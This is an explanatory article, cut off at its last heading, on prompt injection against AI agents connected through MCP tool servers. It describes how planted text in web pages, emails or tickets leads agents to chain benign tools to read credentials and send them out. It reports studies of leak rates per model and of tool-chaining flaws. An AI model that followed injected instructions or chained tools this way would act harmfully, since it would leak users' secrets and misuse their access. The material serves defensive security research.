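# Prompt injection through tools that hold credentials or outbound network access

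## Tool servers, credentials and prompt injection

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools. The model produces only text, and a tool is a function that turns some of that text into an action, such as looking up a forecast, reading a file or sending an email. Prompt injection happens when the model follows text from an untrusted source as if its user had written it. This usually leads to a bad answer in a chatbot without tools, but it can lead to theft in an agent whose tools hold passwords or can post to the internet. The theft can happen even when none of the tools is malicious and all of them work as designed.

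Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), called it the de facto standard for such connections and said it had spread faster than its security model had developed. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

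### One tool call, from request to result

The user sees only the host, an application such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. The host runs the model and connects it to tool servers, programs that each offer one or more tools. Some tool servers run on the user's own machine (one that reads local files, say) and others on a company's computers. The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, is a weather lookup, and it goes roughly like this:

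1. The host asks each server for its list of tools. The server replies with every tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it accepts.
2. The host merges the lists into one registry and shows it to the model.
3. The user asks about the weather in New York, and the host passes the question to the model.
4. The model picks the weather tool and writes out a call, which consists of the tool's name and the city. It cannot run anything itself.
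5. The host intercepts the call, perhaps asks the user to approve it, and sends it to the right server.
6. The server looks up the weather and returns a few lines of text.
7. The host adds those lines to the conversation and runs the model again. The model either answers the user or decides that it needs another tool, in which case the process resumes at step 4.

Older accounts, including the workflow in Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), *Parasites in the Toolchain*, begin with the host opening a connection to each server. The July 2026 revision dropped sessions and the opening handshake (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so every request now stands alone. This changes very little for prompt injection, because the problem starts at step 7.

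At that step the tool's result goes back to the model "as part of the conversation flow", according to the standard's general documentation, Model Context Protocol (2026). The weather report is then in the same context as the user's question, and the model reads both in one pass. A weather report is harmless, but many tools return web pages, emails or bug reports, which put text written by other people in the same context as the user's words.

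Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers; the full history stays with the host. This isolation keeps a weather server from reading a file server's data, but text from one server can still prompt a call to another, because the host gathers everything into one context and the model uses all of it to choose its next call. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, and it leaves the host's developers to decide how, or whether, to ask for approval.

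### Why models follow text their users did not write

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the system leaves text where the model will later read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats that line as an instruction even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

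Databases once had a very similar vulnerability. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model has no separate mechanisms for handling instructions and data. It reads both as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, describes the same problem in the model's architecture, where text from sources of very different trust ends up in a single sequence that passes through the same layers.

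Developers use role tags to mark each stretch of text as the user's, the model's own or a tool's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much these tags matter inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tag varied, the classifier could learn nothing else. They then ran it on a real conversation. In one open model, the classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with everything wrapped in the user's tag, so the model was distinguishing reasoning by how the text sounded rather than by its tag.

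This also applies to data leaks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out data, Ye and colleagues found that success rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is only a correlation, but a rewording test gives better evidence that confusion is a cause. They had attacked models with text that imitated the models' own reasoning, and when they rephrased it to remove the style but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. Tags and warnings still help somewhat, but they "do not create a hard security boundary" (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

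The experiments above don't show that current models usually fall for injections. They used OpenAI models no newer than the GPT-5 family, and even on those, a plain injection into an agent's web page worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model. Newer models do better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 through a web browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the same article reports, attackers got through 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

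The claim that models cannot reliably separate data from instructions depends on what counts as reliable. A 2% error rate that would be excellent in translation is poor in security, because an attacker can leave the same text where thousands of agents will read it. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that catching 95% of attacks, as some products advertise, is "very much a failing grade" by the standards of web security. Benchmarks may also overstate how well models resist attacks. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers, who could adapt their attacks, almost always beat models that had near-perfect benchmark scores. It is less clear whether they could still do so against the models of late 2026.

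### Credentials and egress

The damage a successful injection does depends on what the agent can reach. A credential is a secret that proves a right of access, such as an API key or an access token. Tool servers need credentials to use the services behind them, such as a mailbox, a code repository or a database.

A server on the user's machine typically takes its credentials from environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) directs local servers to do this. Keys are also stored in configuration files, including the one that lists the host's servers, and Zhao and colleagues' main example centers on the theft of that file. Remote servers mostly rely on bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The NSA notes that the protocol does not require anyone to expire or rotate these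 tokens.

The risk depends partly on whether the model sees the credential. A tool that reads files can pull a key into the conversation, where it can leak. Other servers store their token and attach it to each request, so the model never handles it. This protects the token, but an attacker who can steer the tool calls can still use the access it provides. With the GitHub server, for example, the user grants blanket access, and the tools can then read and write across public and private repositories, according to the NSA.

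Egress is any way for data to leave the agent's environment, such as email or web requests. Willison adds that loading an image, or even showing the user a link to click, can pass information to whoever controls the server at that address.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of misuse, the "confused deputy", decades before agents. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, wrote usage statistics to a file in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there,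 the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission to carry out the user's request. Hardy blames neither the user nor the code, which was correct when written and became wrong when the operators added the permission. The compiler acted for both the user who ran it and the operators who licensed it, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a given request. Patching the rules did not work well, because a check for the billing file's name would miss every other sensitive file, and a ban on the whole directory would break legitimate uses. Hardy preferred to replace file names with references that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. The user would give the compiler such a reference, and the compiler would use only that reference to write the user's output.

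An agent is a deputy in the same position. It acts for its user with the user's access, but it also takes in text from people who lack that access. A programmer can rewrite a compiler to keep its two authorities apart, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody knows how to make it do this dependably. He concludes that designers should limit what the deputy can do.

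Tymshare's compiler was dangerous because it had ambient authority, which is permission that a program has merely because of the account it runs under, whatever the task. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, sums up Hardy's case as too much ambient authority. Agents tend to have a lot of it too. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reported that hidden text on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for software projects, could lead coding agents to access sensitive data with the developer's permissions. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, observe that MCP tools often have more ambient authority than they need.

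The standard remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Zhao and colleagues list its absence among the root causes of leaks through MCP, which they find has no fine-grained way to limit what a tool may do in a particular call. The principle is also harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler. Errico and colleagues point out that nobody can predict which tools an agent will call. This flexibility is why people want agents, but an administrator who grants permissions for anything the user might ask ends up granting nearly everything. David C relays a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it is processing. An agent that opens a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. The rule is attractive, but it would prevent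 much of what people now use agents for.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison turned these ideas into a test that users can apply without knowing their history. An agent is in danger when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison calls these "capabilities", meaning things a tool can do. In Hardy's paper, the word refers more narrowly to the special kind of file reference.

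The theft requires all three elements. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the outside channel delivers it. Removing any one stops the theft, even if the model is still just as likely to follow injected instructions. As evidence, Willison points to the fixes for dozens of such attacks on commercial products, collected by June 2025. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outside channel rather than by making the model more resistant. Users who combine tools from different makers have no vendor to do this for them. A single tool can also supply all three elements. The GitHub server could read public issues filed by anyone, access private repositories, and publish their contents in a pull request (a proposed change that others can view).

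The test covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted input and has permission to delete records can do harm even if it has no way to send data out. The test does fit credentials well, because a key is private data that an attacker can keep using after it leaks.

### Malicious servers and misused ones

People probably worry first about installing a malicious agent tool. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, describes a demonstration of one such attack, called tool poisoning, by the security firm Invariant Labs. A user had connected an agent to two servers, an ordinary one for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and one that belonged to an attacker. The attacker's server offered a harmless-looking tool, whose description later changed to include hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the user's message history to the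 attacker.

Willison points out that the WhatsApp server could be vulnerable even without the attacker's server, because anybody can send the user a message. If the message contains instructions and the agent follows them, it reads the history with the WhatsApp server's reading tool and forwards it with the same server's sending tool. Willison did not demonstrate this attack, but the GitHub server had the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues assume the same kind of attacker, who cannot compromise the host, the model or any server, and has only a place to leave text and an address at which to receive data.

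From here on, the subject is the misuse of benign servers. Most of the usual precautions assess what a tool's makers want it to do. The NSA's recommendations, for example, begin with choosing supported projects and auditing their code. The WhatsApp server could rightly pass such an audit and still forward a user's messages the next day because of something a stranger wrote. The other approach removes capabilities regardless of the makers' intent. The agent loses its access to the credential, or its way of sending data out, or never has both while it reads untrusted text. This limits what the agent can do, and a messaging assistant that cannot send messages is of little use. It remains unclear how much more protection removing capabilities provides than careful judgement about whom to trust, and what can guard a capability that the task requires.

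## How an injected instruction links ordinary tools into a leak

The WhatsApp server that worried Willison could both read and send messages. Most tools do only one thing, so a leak through them takes several calls in a row, often to servers developed independently of one another. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao and colleagues describe how planted text can trigger such a series of calls. They call the result a parasitic toolchain because the attacker supplies no tools and relies on those the user has already installed.

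### From a web page to an outgoing email

For example, an agent might have three common tools, for fetching web pages, reading local files and sending email. The user asks it to summarize a web page where an attacker has planted instructions. The leak then happens in three stages, which Zhao and colleagues call parasitic ingestion, privacy collection and privacy disclosure.

Ingestion happens when the fetch brings the planted instructions into the model's context. If the model follows them, collection comes next. The model calls the file reader to open, for example, the configuration file that holds the user's API keys, which adds the keys to the context. For disclosure, the model uses the mail tool to send the keys to an address the attacker chose, and it may well still give the user the summary they asked for.

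All three tools worked as designed. The mail tool's code doesn't refer to the file reader, and the model links them only by choosing to call one after the other during the task.

Zhao and colleagues sort tools by the stage of an attack they can serve. An external ingestion tool fetches text that an attacker may have written, such as web pages, search results or social media posts. A privacy access tool reads sensitive data, such as local files, contact lists or message histories. A network access tool can send or publish arbitrary text to an outside destination. These types match Willison's lethal trifecta almost exactly, but Willison's test applies to a whole agent, whereas labels on single tools can be counted across thousands of servers.

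The same researchers trace the chain to two root causes in MCP. It lacks what they call context-tool isolation, so text that one tool brings in can influence calls to every other tool. It also doesn't enforce least privilege, so a file reader that the user connected for one job stays available, with full access, during every other job. Fixing either would have stopped the leak above. With isolation, the model could still summarise the page, but the page's text couldn't trigger a tool call. Under least privilege, the model would have no file reader or mail tool while summarising a web page. Isolation looks much harder to achieve because models have trouble keeping data and instructions apart.

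### Counting the parts

To find out how common such tools are, Zhao and colleagues built an analysis program, MCP-SEC, and ran it on 1,360 public servers with a total of 12,230 tools. They took the servers from two online directories and a community list, keeping only those packaged with everything they need to run. A language model read the descriptions of all the tools on a server and labelled each tool with the types it seemed to fit. Three people then checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. After this check, 5,666 tools appeared to fit at least one type.

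The researchers then tested the tools in Cursor, a host for writing code. They asked the agent to use each tool by name, where possible on test material such as a fake secret, and checked whether the tool fetched, read or sent what it should. They confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%). A file reader passed just by reading a file when the user asked it to, so a confirmed tool may not have a bug for its maker to fix.

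Of the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, with a few counted in more than one group. The true share of all tools is probably higher than 8.7%, because the researchers could not test some servers. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens for outside services where they could not sign up, and others needed databases or desktop programs, or failed to run. The servers that require an account probably include many that connect to mailboxes or company records, so the count probably misses private-data tools in particular. Counting all 5,666 tools that looked risky on paper would raise the share to 46%.

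Only two tools fitted all three types. One of them runs any command on the user's machine, so it can download a page, read a file and send out the contents without another tool. The servers were nearly as specialised as the tools. Nine had more than one type, and two had all three.

Only two of the 1,360 servers in the census could carry out a whole leak alone, but people connect several servers to one agent, so combinations need checking too. Five servers picked at random would cover all three tool types about 4% of the time, and ten would do so about 21% of the time. Real users don't pick at random, and their risk is probably higher, because someone who wants help with office work will want the web, their files and their email. The tool types also cluster by server purpose, which makes such a set easy to assemble: 28% of the social media servers had a confirmed ingestion tool, 29% of the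 development servers had a private-data tool, and 37% of the email and communication servers had a network tool.

### Ten chains, a hundred runs

A user may have all the tools needed for a leak without any model ever chaining them together, so Zhao and colleagues tested ten chains built from popular tools. Nine combined randomly matched tools from different servers, and the tenth used three mail tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. They planted instructions where each chain's ingestion tool would read them, then made a routine user request in Cursor. They counted a run as a success only if the private data reached the receiver they had chosen. Cursor used its default model setting and executed every tool call without asking for approval.

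Nine of the ten chains succeeded at least once in ten runs, and 36 of the 100 runs ended in a leak. The chain of web fetcher, file reader and Gmail succeeded most often, in eight runs. Two others succeeded six or seven times, and the rest four times or fewer. The Microsoft 365 chain, which never left its own server, succeeded three times. The planted text reached the model's context in every run, but in the runs that failed, the model did not complete the chain.

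"Nine of ten" is a generous score because one success in ten runs is enough to count. It suits an attacker, who can leave the same text for many agents to encounter. A more useful figure for a user is the chance that a single encounter ends in a leak, which averaged 36% here and varied widely between chains.

The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a project-planning board and a tool that creates folders in an online music collection. Zhao and colleagues attribute its failure to the lack of a natural connection between these functions, and they observe that chains of more closely related tools did better. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and they ran each chain only ten times. A chain with a true success rate of 25% would still fail all ten runs about 6% of the time. Two other chains of oddly matched tools succeeded once or twice. If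 the explanation is right, counting every possible combination of tools overstates the danger, and the riskiest sets are the ones people deliberately install because the tools work well together.

Automatic execution affects all of these figures. With approval prompts on, a user could have stopped the leak before the agent opened the file or before it sent the email. But Zhao and colleagues cite usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let their agent run everything without asking.

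### The same chain with other models

The default setting in Cursor is only one way to run an agent, so the researchers took the most successful combination (web fetcher, file reader, Gmail) and tried it with seven models in five hosts. They count Cursor's default setting as one of the seven. The web fetcher and the file reader are both official MCP servers, and the file reader even appears in the standard's own tutorial. Each model faced three fixed versions of the planted text, five times each in every host where it was available. Added up over hosts and versions, the results are:

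| Model | Leaks | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 | 71% |
| Cursor's default setting | 9 | 15 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 | 0% |

The tools were identical, but the leak rate ranged from zero to three quarters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the model's reasoning and safety training, and that a given model behaves much the same in every host. In their data, however, GPT-4.1 leaked in nine of 15 runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding host, and in only three of 60 runs in the other four hosts. Something about a host, perhaps the standing instructions it gives the model, can evidently make a fairly resistant model much more likely to leak.

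GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never leaked, which is a good result but doesn't rule out leaks. If the runs are independent and the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in 75 runs is (1 − *p*)^75, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.9%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore still be about 4%, or about 40 leaks if a thousand agents read the same page.

It is also doubtful that the runs are independent. The 75 runs are five repeats of each of 15 combinations of host and wording, and repeats of one combination tend to give the same result, as GPT-4.1's do. If they always did, the evidence would amount to 15 trials, and the upper limit would be about 18%. Both limits apply only to the three wordings tested, so these trials don't show how the two models would fare against an attacker who keeps rewriting the text until something works.

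The results also don't describe the agents people use today. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired since 30 November 2026 and Claude 3.5 Haiku since February. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 in January 2027. Their successors have resisted injection better in later tests, so 36 leaks in 100 runs is a poor estimate of how often a leading model would leak data now. The census is probably less outdated, because a file reader can still read files whichever model calls it.

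### Chains that show up in source code

Tool descriptions can be vague or missing. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is a much larger study that uses the servers' source code instead. Its program, SCAN-MCP, covers 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, gathered between April and July 2025.

SCAN-MCP finds the code that implements each tool. A language model then marks where data enters that code and where it could do harm, such as in a command, a file write or a network request. Next, the model judges, for each pair of tools on a server, whether the output or side effect of one could feed the other, as when one tool writes a file that another later opens. Fixed rules then discard implausible chains. A chain must begin with input that an outsider could control, end in an operation that affects the server or exposes data to the network, pass data along at least one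 of its links, and contain no more than four tools.

For whatever is left, the model drafts a demonstration and specifies an effect that should be visible if it works. Zha and colleagues call this a report. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) concerned chains of tools and the rest concerned single tools.

Most of the reports are predictions that nobody has tested. To check their accuracy, the researchers sampled 100 servers, which had 150 reports between them. They rebuilt each case on an isolated virtual machine and looked for the predicted effect. It appeared in 124 cases (83%), made up of 105 of the 130 single-tool reports and 19 of the 20 chains. Some of the other 26 failed only because a login or a storage service was unavailable.

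The sample's confirmation rate of about 95% can't be applied to all 8,422 reported chains, because the sample is too small and too unlike the whole. The 19 confirmed chains came from just nine servers. Servers with 50 or more tools account for 31% of the chain reports overall but none in the sample. Many of the reports also overlap, and grouping similar ones reduces the number of chains to 6,848. Zha and colleagues say that the totals do not measure how common confirmed flaws are. The program's filters also remove some real problems. When the researchers switched them off, they confirmed 44 more problems on the same 100 servers, including eight chains, but had to check 369 extra reports to find them.

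As a control, the researchers returned the machine to its clean starting state for each of the 19 confirmed chains and called only the last tool, with the same privileges and several forms of input. The predicted effect never appeared. In these cases, the harm came from the sequence, and a reviewer who examined only the final tool would have found nothing to object to. Three existing scanners found no chains on the same 100 servers; as the researchers ran them, all three assess tools one at a time. A language model that only read the raw code found six.

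One chain involved a widely used server for controlling a web browser, which has separate tools for opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file. In sequence, these tools can open an attacker's page, click its upload button and send it a private file from the user's machine, though each tool seems harmless on its own. The vendor first considered the report outside the project's security scope, then patched the handling of uploads about two weeks later. Another server had one tool that refused dangerous commands and a second that wrote files. The first tool checked the text of a command but not the contents of any file the command would run, so an attacker could use the file-writing tool to get around the check.

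SCAN-MCP assumes a stronger attacker than Zhao and colleagues, whose attacker can only leave text for an agent to find. The attacker in *Agent Smith in Action* is a remote user without special privileges who can call the tools, either directly through a programming interface or by prompting an agent. The researchers confirmed chains by calling the tools themselves, which shows that the tools can do the damage together but not whether planted text would lead a model through the steps. Many of the chains also end in something other than a leak, such as running a forbidden command.

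SCAN-MCP searches only for chains within one server, while nine of the ten chains that Zhao and colleagues tried spanned several servers. Nobody has yet counted the cross-server chains in the code of real servers. There should be far more of them than single-server chains, because the number of possible tool pairs grows with the square of the number of tools.

Security researchers have begun to treat this pattern as a separate problem. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists the chaining of individually compliant tools as its own class. *ChainWatch* (2026) reports that a review of the literature up to April 2026 found no published defence aimed at attacks in which each call looks harmless on its own.

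### Secrets that travel without an attacker

If the danger comes from combining tools, secrets should sometimes end up in the wrong place even when nobody is attacking. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MCPHunt*. They gave agents 147 office and programming tasks and eight harmless servers, including ones for files, databases and a web browser. The material the agents had to work with contained fake credentials. Each was a unique string, so a program could record whenever an agent read it in one place and wrote it to another.

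The researchers' main measure excludes tasks that told the agent to copy everything, because the user is responsible for a password copied that way. It covers tasks that asked for a summary, a report or a script, which the agent could have completed without including the secret. No one had planted any instructions in these runs, yet the agents carried credentials across in 11.5% of them with GPT-5.2, 13.5% with GPT-5.4, 27.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.3% with MiniMax M2.7, the worst of the five models.

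Whether credentials moved depended heavily on the data's route. With GPT-5.4, across all tasks, they moved in 74% of the runs that copied material from a web page to local storage and in none of the runs where the agent came across a secret while doing something else. Li and colleagues suggest that a web page arrives as one block of text, so an agent has to filter it line by line to leave out the secret, which agents often fail to do. In a simple statistical comparison, the type of route accounted for 62% of the variation and the choice of model for 32%, though the researchers warn against interpreting these shares as causal.

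The secret stayed within reach of the user's own tools, in a second file or another database, so these were not thefts. The study supports the claim that individually safe permissions can be unsafe together, because each read and each write was harmless on its own. The tasks are artificial, and the program could detect a secret only if an agent copied it letter for letter, so it did not count paraphrased or encoded secrets.

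Li and colleagues' results appear to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that the outcome depended almost entirely on the model, but the two studies varied different things. Zhao and colleagues tested different models on one fixed chain that included an attack. Li and colleagues also varied the route and included no attack, so the most important difference between models, how well they resist one, could not affect the results. The model's behaviour could still matter a lot in their study. When they added detailed instructions about what to leave out, GPT-5.4's rate on the main measure fell from 13.9% to 0.3%. The same instructions worked much less well on MiniMax M2.7, which still moved credentials in 27% of runs over all risky tasks, down from 51%.

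A leak is possible only if the connected tools allow it, and how often a planted instruction then causes one depends on the model. The tools are much easier to check when deciding what to connect. A user can go through a list of tools in a few minutes and see whether it covers all three types, and the answer holds until a tool or its permissions change. Estimating the model's failure rate takes hundreds of trials, and the rate can shift with the next version, the host or the wording of the attack. However, the check flags nearly every useful agent. An assistant that can read the web and its user's files and answer their email covers all three types by design, and the check doesn't show which type the user could do without.

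## How benign tool servers reach credentials

A list of tool types helps only if each label covers everything the tool can do, and often it doesn't. For example, a tool for managing a code repository can usually read private data, even though its label doesn't suggest this. The program behind it usually runs with its user's full permissions, so it can open any file the user can, including those that hold passwords and keys.

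### Three routes to a secret

Sometimes a server reads a secret stored elsewhere on the machine. A developer's computer typically holds many, such as private keys for logging in to other machines and access tokens in configuration files. A repository server can read all of these, even though it doesn't need them. When a tool reads a file containing a secret, it returns the contents as an ordinary result, which puts the secret in the model's context.

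A server can also expose a secret of its own, such as a key in its environment variables or an access token that the host sends it. The secret can end up in a reply if, for example, an error message includes the server's settings. Tokens can leak through a server's cache or logs. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that anyone who obtains a token can make requests that look legitimate.

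In other cases the attacker never sees the credential, because the agent uses it on the attacker's behalf. Errico and colleagues describe a customer support agent with access to a company's data warehouses. A customer can't query those warehouses but can write a support ticket, and the agent that reads the ticket may follow instructions in it. If it does, the server attaches its credential to the agent's query as usual. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on agents connected to GitHub and to the database service Supabase.

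Which precautions help depends on whether the attacker steals a key or only acts through the agent. Revoking a stolen key locks the attacker out, but an attacker who acts through the agent has no key to revoke, and the service's records show only requests from the usual account.

In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE database, a public catalogue of software flaws, and found 119 records up to February 2026 that mentioned MCP. They kept 24 after removing unrelated uses of the acronym and incomplete entries. In 18 of the 24 (75%), the software failed to check its input properly. Five were path traversal flaws, which let a caller reach files outside the intended folder, and one involved credentials written into the code. The list probably misses most cases in which an agent misuses a tool's access, because CVE records describe defects and the tool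 may have none.

### Approving a call does not confine the server

The host starts a local tool server as a separate process, and the operating system gives that process the user's permissions before the user has approved any tool call. Many hosts ask the user to approve each call, but once a call is approved, the server's code decides which files to open. A repository tool can therefore open a key file outside the project without triggering a second prompt.

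Approval still has some value because a user who reads the arguments may notice an unexpected file path. This check fails when the path looks right but leads to a symbolic link that points elsewhere, or when the server does more than the arguments suggest. The user also has to know which files the tool should touch, and the approval prompt usually doesn't show this.

MCP had a feature called roots that let a host tell a server which folders to work in. The protocol never enforced these limits. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it leaves the enforcement of file access to each server or host. The July 2026 revision deprecated roots, and the release-candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) suggests using tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration instead. Users lose little protection, since a faulty server could ignore its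 roots anyway.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a host that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact command it will run and get their approval. It only recommends running the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges, so a host can meet every requirement and still give a repository server access to the user's whole disk.

### Filesystem capability laundering

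Huang and colleagues call the resulting weakness "filesystem capability laundering". A tool has it when an attacker can steer its arguments so that it reads or writes files beyond what its stated purpose covers. The formal definition compares what an attacker can make the tool do with what the tool has good reason to do:

- *t* is the tool, and *a* is one set of values for its arguments.
- E(*t*, *a*) is the set of file effects of that call. Each effect pairs a file with either "read" or "write".
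- A(*t*) is the set of all argument values that an attacker can bring about through text the agent reads.
- Reach(*t*) gathers the effects of every call in A(*t*), so it is everything an attacker can make the tool read or write.
- *d* is the deployment, meaning the server's version, its launch settings, the folder it should work in and the files present at the start.
- B(*t*; *d*) is the set of reads and writes that the tool's name, description and input schema justify in that deployment.

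The tool launders capability when

Reach(*t*) ⊈ B(*t*; *d*),

that is, when Reach(*t*) contains at least one read or write that B(*t*; *d*) does not.

One example is a tool that adds files to the next commit, the next saved version of a code repository. If the user sets up the server for one project, B covers reading and writing in the project's folder and reading the libraries the server needs to run. If the tool accepts a path to any file on the machine, Reach also includes the user's private keys, and the tool launders capability. A working check that rejects paths outside the project would bring Reach back within B.

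The deployment matters because the same code can pass in one setting and fail in another. If the user had set up the server for their entire home folder, reading a key there would fall within B, although the leak would be just as harmful. In the extreme case, a general file reader's contract may cover every file, so opening a file of API keys would not count as laundering. Repairing every tool that meets the definition would therefore leave file readers, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' most successful chain, as dangerous as before.

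Developers rarely write down B, the intended boundary, so a reviewer has to infer it. Huang and colleagues treat launch settings, documented workspace folders and a developer's own path checks as strong evidence of it. A tool's name is much weaker evidence. If the name mentions build logs, the tool should probably read only build logs, but the name doesn't establish where those logs are or what else the developer meant to allow.

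The definition does not depend on the model, so a tool can launder capability even if every current model would refuse to make the harmful call.

### From 21,097 servers to 150 cases

To look for laundering at scale, Huang and colleagues built a program called MCP-FSD. It collects servers from public registries, tries to run them, searches their code for risky file operations and tests selected candidates. The counts at successive stages use different units:

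| Stage | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in nine registries | 21,097 | servers |
| Local and open-source, selected for a trial run | 7,222 | servers |
| Triaged after a successful start | 4,806 | servers |
| Triaged, with signs of file access | 2,131 | servers |
| Triaged, with file access outside their category | 787 | servers |
| Flagged by the code search | 2,818 | servers |
| Confirmed in the tests | 150 | pairs of a tool and a sandbox policy |

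Of the servers triaged, 787 (16.4%) showed signs of file access although a language model judged their main function to be something else, such as storing an assistant's memories or helping with code. Many such servers have good reasons to use files. A memory server, for example, has to keep its memories somewhere. Huang and colleagues treat the mismatch as a reason to look closer. They had no independent labels to check it against, and a language model produced both the categories and the signs of file access.

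One server can have several vulnerable tools, so dividing the 150 confirmed cases by the 787 servers, or by any other server count, does not give the share of servers that are vulnerable. The sample is also selective. Only about a third of the catalogue reached the trial run, one registry supplied 84% of the successful starts, and nearly all the servers that ran used Python or Node, a system for running JavaScript. The study therefore provides little evidence about hosted services or programs that need a complicated setup.

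The code search, which produced 10,304 findings, gives some idea of why these flaws occur. About 36% of the findings concerned paths that the code did not check at all, and 62% belonged to categories for flawed checks. Python servers more often omitted the check, while Node servers more often had a faulty one. Huang and colleagues attribute the faulty checks partly to MCP's TypeScript kit, which has no ready-made function for keeping a path inside a folder, so each developer has to write one. A shared function could prevent many of these mistakes. However, only 38 of the 150 confirmed cases involved getting past an explicit check, so the search alone is a poor guide to which problems lead to leaks.

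For each candidate, MCP-FSD first estimated B. A language model drafted a list of permitted folders from the server's launch settings and the tool's description and schema, and the program added other files that the code appeared to need. It then planted a fake credential outside the permitted area and a harmless file inside it, and ran three tests:

1. **Attack without a sandbox.** The program calls the tool with arguments aimed at the fake credential. The test succeeds if the credential's contents come back in the reply.
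2. **Normal use with a sandbox.** The program runs the server in a sandbox that enforces the estimated boundary, and uses the tool on the harmless file. The tool has to work as intended.
3. **Attack with the sandbox.** The program repeats the attack from the first test inside the sandbox. The credential must not come back.

The first test shows that the flaw is real. The second is needed because a sandbox that blocked everything would pass the third test but be useless. In 136 of the 150 cases, the program decided the outcome by searching for the exact text of the planted secret. In the other 14, it used different evidence, such as a file the tool had written.

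All 150 cases passed all three tests because only cases that passed were counted. If a sandbox had broken a tool's normal function or let an attack through, that case would have been excluded, so the 150 cases don't give a success rate for sandboxes. Calculating one would require counting every candidate that leaked in the first test, including those that failed one of the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that isolating the process "reliably enforces least-privilege boundaries", but their result supports only the narrower claim that in each of these cases some boundary stopped the tested attack and left the tested normal use intact.

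The boundaries are also estimates, and nobody has measured their accuracy. A boundary that is too tight makes legitimate access look like a violation, while one that is too loose hides real violations. The program could make a boundary too loose by adding files because the code appears to need them. The tests also assume that the agent makes the tool call, so they show which tools would leak a credential if an injection succeeded, but not how often one would succeed.

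### Two repairs to one Git server

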